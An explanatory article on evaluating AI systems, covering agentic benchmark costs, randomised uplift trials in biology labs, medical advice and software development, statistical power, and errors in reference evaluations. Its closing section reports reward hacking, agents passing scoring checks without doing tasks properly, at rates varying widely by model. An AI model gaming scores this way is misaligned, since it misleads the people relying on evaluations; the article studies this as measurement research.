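Agentic trials are expensive partly because each attempt is long. Song, Sutawika and colleagues estimate that, at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19, about 200 times as much as an MMLU question. According to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, running nine models once on nine agentic benchmarks cost the Holistic Agent Leaderboard about $40,000.

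Evaluators can often make static benchmarks much cheaper to run with little loss of accuracy. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of static tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Others cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate a model's full score to within about 2%. This works because many questions are redundant. A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't affect the ranking.

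The same idea helps much less with agents. One researcher kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved, which preserved the ranking but reduced the cost only 2 to 3.5 times. Agentic benchmarks have fewer tasks, so cutting SWE-bench Verified a hundredfold would leave just five, and each result depends more on chance. Removing the easiest and hardest tasks also changes the average success rate, so the rate on the smaller test can't be used directly as an estimate of the rate on the full set.

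Evaluators who care about reliability need more attempts at each task. Running each task on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reduces the cost of each attempt by replacing live tools with stored responses. Evaluators can make its tasks longer or add misleading options, and all 13 models tested did worse as the tasks became harder in these ways. But with stored responses, an agent can't damage its environment in unexpected ways, which is how many of the failures in *ChainSWE* began.

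PACE needs no agentic trials for a new model, and it costs about a hundredth as much as running enough agentic tasks to get equally good predictions. But calibrating it requires agentic runs, and at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, running all four agentic benchmarks costs about $1,270 per model, or nearly $18,000 for 14 models. Song, Sutawika and colleagues warn that predictions may get worse for models with a different design or training method, so developers would have to repeat some of those runs as new models appear.

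## Do AI benchmark scores predict what people achieve with AI help?

Most people use AI by describing a problem to a chatbot, reading the reply and deciding what to do, whereas an agent working alone decides how to use its own answers. A benchmark score predicts how well people will do with a chatbot only if they give it the relevant information, recognise a good answer and can act on it. In two large randomised trials, one in a biology laboratory and one on medical questions, people with access to strong models did no better on the main measures than people who relied on ordinary sources such as search engines.

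Small failure rates at these three stages compound, as they do over an agent's steps. If users get through each stage 80% of the time, only 51% will succeed, even with a model that is always right when it has the full facts.

### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers set everyone the same task and randomly choose who may use AI. The control group keeps whatever it would otherwise use, usually the internet, because the researchers want to know what AI adds to existing resources. Where possible, graders score the results without knowing who had AI. The uplift is the difference between the two success rates,

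$$U = P(\text{success} \mid \text{AI}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no AI}),$$

or sometimes their ratio. A benchmark score provides no information about the second term. If most people can already do a task with a search engine, even a perfect model will produce little uplift.

Researchers can also compare people using two different models, instead of people with and without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

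### The Active Site trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to Luca Righetti of METR, this created uncertainty about whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. Righetti and the research nonprofit Active Site set up a trial to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in detail.

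The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests about dangerous biology.

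Participants worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use. Three core tasks modelled the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Active Site reports each task's success rates in its own summary.

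| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

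Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They underestimated how hard the work was and overestimated how much AI would help. Allowing for chance, the true effect of AI could be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 7, so the trial is strong evidence against the 15-point gain they expected. It is much weaker evidence against their view that AI would roughly double the success rate, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. There were only nine completions in total, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

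More detailed measures suggest that AI probably helped a little. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. The steps come in sequence, so someone who reaches the fifth has also completed the first four, which makes this weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, though the difference in how many succeeded just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

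Righetti reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they learned the trial's results and saw each other's forecasts.

### Novices at a computer and in a smaller laboratory study

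*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found far more uplift when novices answered benchmark questions themselves. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with several leading models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computer tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

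AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. On the virology test that had raised concern about o3, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, compared with 22% for experts who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

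The outcome in this study was the benchmark score itself, so it tests whether people can get good answers out of a model, but not whether those answers lead to successful laboratory work. Even getting good answers was difficult. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49%, but novices who could have copied its answers scored 25%. Novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, by 28% to 21%, but a few had found questions from it posted online.

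Novices did no better with AI on one set of tasks, scoring 53% with it and 58% without. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage of having a model find and explain the right source. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

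The review suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. That fits the two 2026 studies, but they also differed in other ways. The laboratory tasks required many correct decisions in sequence, each followed by careful work, while a benchmark question requires one good answer. Working on a computer doesn't guarantee uplift either. The review describes earlier studies by OpenAI and RAND in which people produced written answers or plans, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the older models tested.

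A small study at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, gave a more hopeful result for AI in physical work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a common three-day procedure that makes harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the researchers' counts add up to four and two successes, although they state the second total as three. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what either group could have done without that help.

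The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice can fail. When the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A written question about the same procedure probably wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it wouldn't involve a particular machine. The later version didn't seem to have this problem, but participants said its long answers slowed them down.

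### Was the problem in the hands or in the advice?

Novices' lack of manual skill, which they couldn't get from text, could explain the Active Site result, but the evidence is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. But growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor, was the easiest core task. More than half of the control group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with it.

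The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list using information they could analyse on a computer, which required no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 eventually succeeded, which made laboratory technique look like the main obstacle.

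*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, 2026) checked this using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, which is a success rate of 41% rather than 21%.

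If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, the AI group's success rate on this task would have been about 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. The reanalysis also covers only the AI group. Hong and colleagues report that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but their count for the control group may have the same flaw.

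It is hard to tell whether weak models or poor use of them held participants back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice and handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. The newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants, so a novice may now get good advice without asking better questions. This makes greater uplift plausible today, but better advice in a test doesn't show that more novices would finish the work.

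Some evidence suggests that participants didn't use the models fully. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of a failed experiment. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit, and people may have turned to AI more often because they were struggling. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

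### Members of the public with medical questions

A similar failure occurred in a trial where people only had to read and type, so manual skill can't explain it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios about everyday health problems, such as a persistent headache. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five responses (from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance), and listed the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever sources they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used search engines or trusted websites, often the National Health Service's.

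When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with the people using the models, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

| Source of help | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions listed per answer (95% interval) |
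|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Usual sources | | | 0.55–0.67 |

Some of the loss occurred before the model replied. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording could also change the models' advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

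More of the loss came after the models made their suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but at most about half of those users got a correct answer from it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

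The scoring makes this gap look larger because an answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant, which favours longer lists. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, and it matters more for a patient's safety. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, while their users chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Much of the failure to choose the right care was therefore already visible when the researchers tested the models without users.

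Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the results. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Across topics and models, the models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with the success rates of people using them. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, but fewer than 20% of people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

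The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their choices of care also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. There was no sign that simulated patients and people found the same conditions hard to identify, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a modest relation. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated it and might have tried to fix the wrong scenarios.

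*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the step of turning a patient's own words into a well-formed medical question. Doctors do this by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. A benchmark question that already includes the history leaves out much of what a doctor contributes.

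### Newer models and better-prepared users

The Oxford team collected its data in 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may produce better questions or clearer explanations, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with them. Tests without human users give mixed evidence. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

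*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. A response, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that such failures come partly from giving models exam-style instructions instead of messages like those patients write.

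Users with relevant training may gain more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed patients with diseases of the joints and immune system. Those with a language model got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students probably knew better than the public which details to mention and which suggestions made sense. They also had more room to improve: in one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with AI found the right diagnosis, and none of those without it did. However, Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

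A company can also make a chatbot more useful without changing the underlying model. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) recruited 802 American adults who used Google's health app to prepare for medical appointments. Some had a chatbot that guided them through a structured conversation, and others had one built on the same model with minimal instructions. Participants rated the structured chatbot higher, and so did clinicians who didn't know which version they were judging. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether either version was better than a search engine. The clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated with the participants' ratings, so a developer who asks only experts to grade the conversations can't tell which ones patients found useful.

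## What if the expensive evaluation is itself wrong?

Biology benchmarks suggested that AI would help novices in a laboratory, but the Active Site trial found no clear benefit. This disagreement shows only that at least one of the two evaluations is a poor guide to the target outcome. The trial was more realistic and took much more work, but realistic evaluations have errors too, and the cheaper evaluation is sometimes closer to the truth.

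### METR's two trials of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to find out how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI, and the developers reported how long they spent on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

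The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Machine learning experts had predicted savings of 38%, and economics experts had predicted 39%.

Earlier experiments had also found that AI makes programmers faster. In one, the speed-up was 56%, but the task was to write a very basic web server that passed tests the programmers could see. Other studies counted lines of code or the number of changes, which AI can increase without making anyone more productive. Becker and colleagues also looked for flaws in their own trial. They considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on ten. They think the experiment's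 design was unlikely to be the main cause, but they couldn't rule it out.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR started in August 2025. It was much larger than the first, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers needed an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR judged these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit.

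The trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 a growing number refused to take part on those terms. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

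Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each, with or without AI. The other two take ten hours each without AI and one hour each with it. AI would cut the total from 36 hours to 18, but if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving. Random assignment can't prevent this error, because the developer chooses the tasks before the researchers randomize them.

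METR's data offer some support for this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those that benefited most, the overall speed-up would be about 20% instead of 6%. But TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, including the one-hour cut-off, and nobody has data on the missing tasks.

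Other problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers let an AI agent work on one task while they did another, so they couldn't easily say how long each had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. The first trial also let developers choose their tasks, so it may have had some of the same bias, though probably less, since fewer people relied on AI then.

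### How large an effect can a trial miss?

Even an unbiased trial can mislead if it is too small. The *power* of a trial is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest effect that the trial has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting. Lecture slides from Princeton University give the formula

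$$\text{MDE} = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}) \times \text{SE},$$

where SE is the standard error of the estimated effect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

The Active Site trial had about 76 people in each group, and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with AI, and each group has $n$ people, then

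$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.066$ and $n = 76$, the smallest detectable $p_1$ is about 0.22, because the standard error is then about 0.055 and 2.8 times that is roughly 15 percentage points. AI would have had to more than triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used gives nearly the same answer.

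| True success rate with AI (6.6% without) | Chance of a significant result with 76 per group | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1,030 |
| 13.2% | 28% | 320 |
| 22% | 79% | 77 |
| 30% | 97% | 39 |

Four people with AI succeeded, compared with five without it. The difference wouldn't have been significant even if 11 people with AI had succeeded, so the actual count is stronger evidence against a large benefit than the lack of significance alone. It still doesn't rule out that AI doubles the success rate.

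Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 76 people per group and a success rate this low, the observed difference usually has to be around 10 points to be significant. If AI really raised the success rate by 6.6 points, the average significant result would show a gain of about 12 points, nearly twice the true benefit. Repeating the test with more people corrects this, and is easiest for websites. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, used high-powered tests to check whether rounded shapes on web pages attract more clicks, and found little or no effect.

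A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but makes a trial more likely to miss real effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for new causal claims at 0.5% instead of 5%. In a trial of Active Site's size, that would raise the minimum detectable effect from about 15 points to more than 21. The stricter threshold is a poor choice if the purpose is to find out whether AI makes something dangerous easier, because missing a real effect may then be worse than a false alarm.

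### What can go wrong in an uplift study

More participants won't fix a flaw in a study's design. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, fewer than the Active Site trial, and biology was the most common subject.

The AI model can change during a study. One interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, and the research team could no longer get the earlier version. If the company changes the model for everyone at once, the comparison between people with and without AI remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of two models. If participants get different versions at the same time, the researchers can't say what they have tested. They can avoid both problems if the company agrees to keep one version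 available until the study ends.

People in the control group may also use AI. In a drug trial, patients on placebo usually can't get the drug, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If 20% of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI, a true gain of 10 points will look like 8. Active Site blocked chatbots on the laptops and network that participants used. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study, though excluding them didn't change any conclusions. Some of the interviewees suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their payment.

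How much people benefit also depends on how well they use AI. An interviewee at an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about AI. Another complained that people confuse how much a model helps today's users with how much it would help after a few years in which everyone got better at using it. A trial measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model may need to know the second.

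The participants may also differ from the people researchers are worried about. Researchers can't recruit would-be terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and face different obstacles. The same problem occurs in harmless fields, where one interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers can also study only a few tasks, and AI that doesn't help with one way of making a weapon may still help with another.

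Finally, participants know whether they have access to AI. If they expect it to be very good, they may try harder or check its answers less carefully. Graders who don't know which group a participant belongs to can prevent bias in the scoring, but not in the participants' behaviour.

Cheating and inexperience make AI look less useful than it could be, but other features of a trial could have the opposite effect. For example, participants in the Active Site trial had a fully equipped laboratory, so they could act on advice that someone working in a garage couldn't follow. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in an essay for METR (2026) that nobody knows yet whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

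### When the experts' answers are wrong

Where a question has a definite answer, experts can usually provide a more reliable reference than a trial can, but they make mistakes too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their answers from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model run as an agent, at first seemed to have got several wrong. But when the researchers consulted the physicists, subtle errors came to light in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answers to the affected problems all proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

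Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. If a key is wrong on five questions out of 50, a perfect model will score 90%, and a weaker model that makes the same mistakes as the experts may score higher.

Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six benchmarks. One problem asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, although the answers differ by a factor of four. Of the 308 errors the physicists traced, 194 came from the question or its official answer, 95 from the grading, and only 19 from the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, although it equals the official answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

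On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions on which the grader had rejected every answer the model gave. This saves expert time, but it can overcorrect the score. Suppose the answer key is wrong on ten of 100 questions. A model answers 87 questions correctly, including seven of those ten, and on the other three it makes the same mistake as the key. It gets 83 points, 80 for correct answers and three for shared mistakes. If experts check only the rejected answers, they will add seven points and raise the score to 90, three more than the correct 87. To find the shared mistakes, they would also have to check a random sample of the accepted answers.

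*TheoPhysEval* could also have missed shared mistakes, because some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. An answer reached with AI help is a less independent check on another AI model, particularly if both models learned from the same flawed paper.

### How random errors can hide a good proxy

The mistakes in a reference evaluation don't have to favour one side to cause trouble. Suppose the reference result is $F = T + E$, where $T$ is the truth and $E$ is a random error unrelated to the truth or to the proxy result $G$. The error makes $F$ more variable without making it move more closely with $G$, so the correlation falls:

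$$\text{corr}(G, F) = \text{corr}(G, T)\,\sqrt{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)}.$$

The quantity $\lambda$ is the *reliability* of the reference evaluation. It is 1 if there is no random error and close to 0 if the results are almost entirely noise.

A laboratory might test many robot policies whose true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Its simulator is excellent, and the simulated scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the true rates. The correlation the laboratory can expect to measure between simulated and real results depends on how many times it tests each policy on the real robot.

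| Real trials per policy | Reliability of the real trials | Apparent correlation with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

If the laboratory ran ten real trials per policy, it might wrongly reject the simulator as a poor predictor. The results of those trials would have a correlation of only 0.53 with the true success rates, so the simulator would rank the policies much better than the trials would.

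Evaluators can estimate the reliability by repeating the reference evaluation on some of the cases. If two equally careful experts rate the same answers independently, the correlation between their ratings estimates $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, even a perfect automated judge would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with a single expert's ratings. A judge whose correlation with one expert is 0.6 would therefore have a correlation of about 0.6/0.71 ≈ 0.85 with the truth. Averaging the ratings of four experts would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8.

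Repeated ratings reveal only the errors that experts make independently. If all the experts learned the same mistaken rule, they will agree, and the reliability will look high. More ratings won't remove a shared error, which can also do more damage than random ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in METR's time horizons, which depend on how long people took to do each task. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But if every human time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The estimated time for horizons to double, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

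### Finding out which evaluation is at fault

Evaluators can test a reference evaluation on cases where the right result is already known. For example, METR's maintainers reviewed human patches that had previously been accepted, which showed how strict the maintainers were. An uplift study could similarly add a third group that gets advice from an experienced biologist. If this group also did no better than the control group, the tasks were probably too hard, or the study too short, for any advice to make a difference. If it did much better, a finding that AI gave no benefit would be more convincing.

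Evaluators can also write down in advance what they expect and what they would conclude from each possible result. METR collected predictions before its first trial, and Active Site did so before its results were known, so nobody could claim afterwards that the outcome had been obvious. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues would also ask experts, before a study starts, how well its tasks represent the real activity. Experts who have accepted the tasks will find it harder to dismiss the study just because they dislike the result.

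When the proxy and the reference still disagree, a third measure can help if it doesn't share their weaknesses. METR has tried several since its second trial of developers had problems. In the trial that compared Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, METR gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program for fine-tuning models, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Nobody had to work without AI, either. But the trial covered only one task, and it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

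A survey avoids these limits but depends on people's judgement. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. These figures are probably too high, since the developers in the first trial thought AI was saving them time while it was slowing them down. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that result. METR has also examined 5,305 records of its staff's work with a coding agent to see whether such records could give an upper limit on the benefit.

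Another survey would add little, because its respondents would probably make the same mistake. The second trial is a better check on the survey because its main bias is in the opposite direction. It left out tasks on which AI helps most, while people asked about their own work tend to exaggerate the benefit. The true benefit in early 2026 was therefore probably between the trial's estimates and the survey's, although the two can't be compared exactly because the trial measured time per task and the survey measured the value of people's work.

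## How long does a check stay valid?

A proxy that agrees with a good reference evaluation today may disagree with it next year, even if nobody changes the proxy. This can happen when evaluators test a different kind of system, when people use the system in a different setting, or when developers start optimising for the proxy's score. These changes don't follow a schedule, so a check doesn't stay valid for any fixed length of time.

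### Surrogates and new classes of drug

Researchers have studied whether progression-free survival can stand in for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer. In *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*, Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020) describe how the answer changed as new drugs arrived. An analysis of only modern chemotherapy trials found a strong trial-level association, meaning that treatments that delayed progression more also extended life more. A later analysis that added targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules, found a weaker association. The patients also differed, since doctors give anti-EGFR drugs, one class of targeted drugs, only to people whose tumours lack certain mutations.

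To find out whether the surrogate works for a new class, researchers could fit a line to the trials of that class alone. But there may be only a few such trials, which leaves the slope very uncertain. Pooling the trials of every class gives a precise slope that may be wrong for the new one. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise. It gives each class $j$ its own slope $\lambda_{1j}$ but assumes that the slopes come from a common distribution,

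$$\lambda_{1j} \sim N(\beta_1, \xi_1^2),$$

where $\beta_1$ is the average slope and $\xi_1$ is how much slopes vary between classes. The model treats the intercepts in the same way. It pulls each class's estimate towards the average, and it pulls harder when the class has few trials or when the classes are similar.

Suppose the slopes of well-studied classes average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a few trials of a new class give a slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3. The new class's own trials get a weight of 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.31, so the combined estimate is 0.31 × 0.1 + 0.69 × 0.6 ≈ 0.45, and the standard error falls from 0.30 to about 0.17. This improves the estimate if the new drugs resemble the old ones. But if they work differently and the true slope is 0.1, including the older classes makes the estimate less accurate, and the 95% interval, from 0.12 to 0.77,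 excludes the true value.

Papanikos and colleagues call this danger excessive shrinkage, and their second model reduces it. For each class, the model allows for the slope either to come from the common distribution or to be unrelated to the others. The better the first possibility fits the data, the more the class's estimate borrows from the other classes. In the example, a slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3 is compatible with both possibilities, so the answer would depend mostly on what the researchers assumed beforehand. Sharing evidence between classes made the estimates for colorectal cancer more precise, but for a class with no trials, researchers can only assume that it resembles the others.

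### Different errors for different AI models

As with a new class of drug, a proxy may be wrong about a new AI model in a way it wasn't about earlier ones. *Reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies a scoring system without doing the task properly, is a clear example. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how often agents built on 20 models cheat in this way, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to the news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The uncertainty is considerable (for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but small compared with the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

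No single correction could work for both Astra and Flash. If each passed 70% of the tasks on a benchmark, cheated as often as it did in Gray Swan's tests, and earned an undeserved pass with every cheat, Astra's honest success rate would be 69.2% and Flash's 7.2%. An evaluator who subtracted the average cheating rate, 31.8 points, would give both models 38.2% and conclude that they were equally good.

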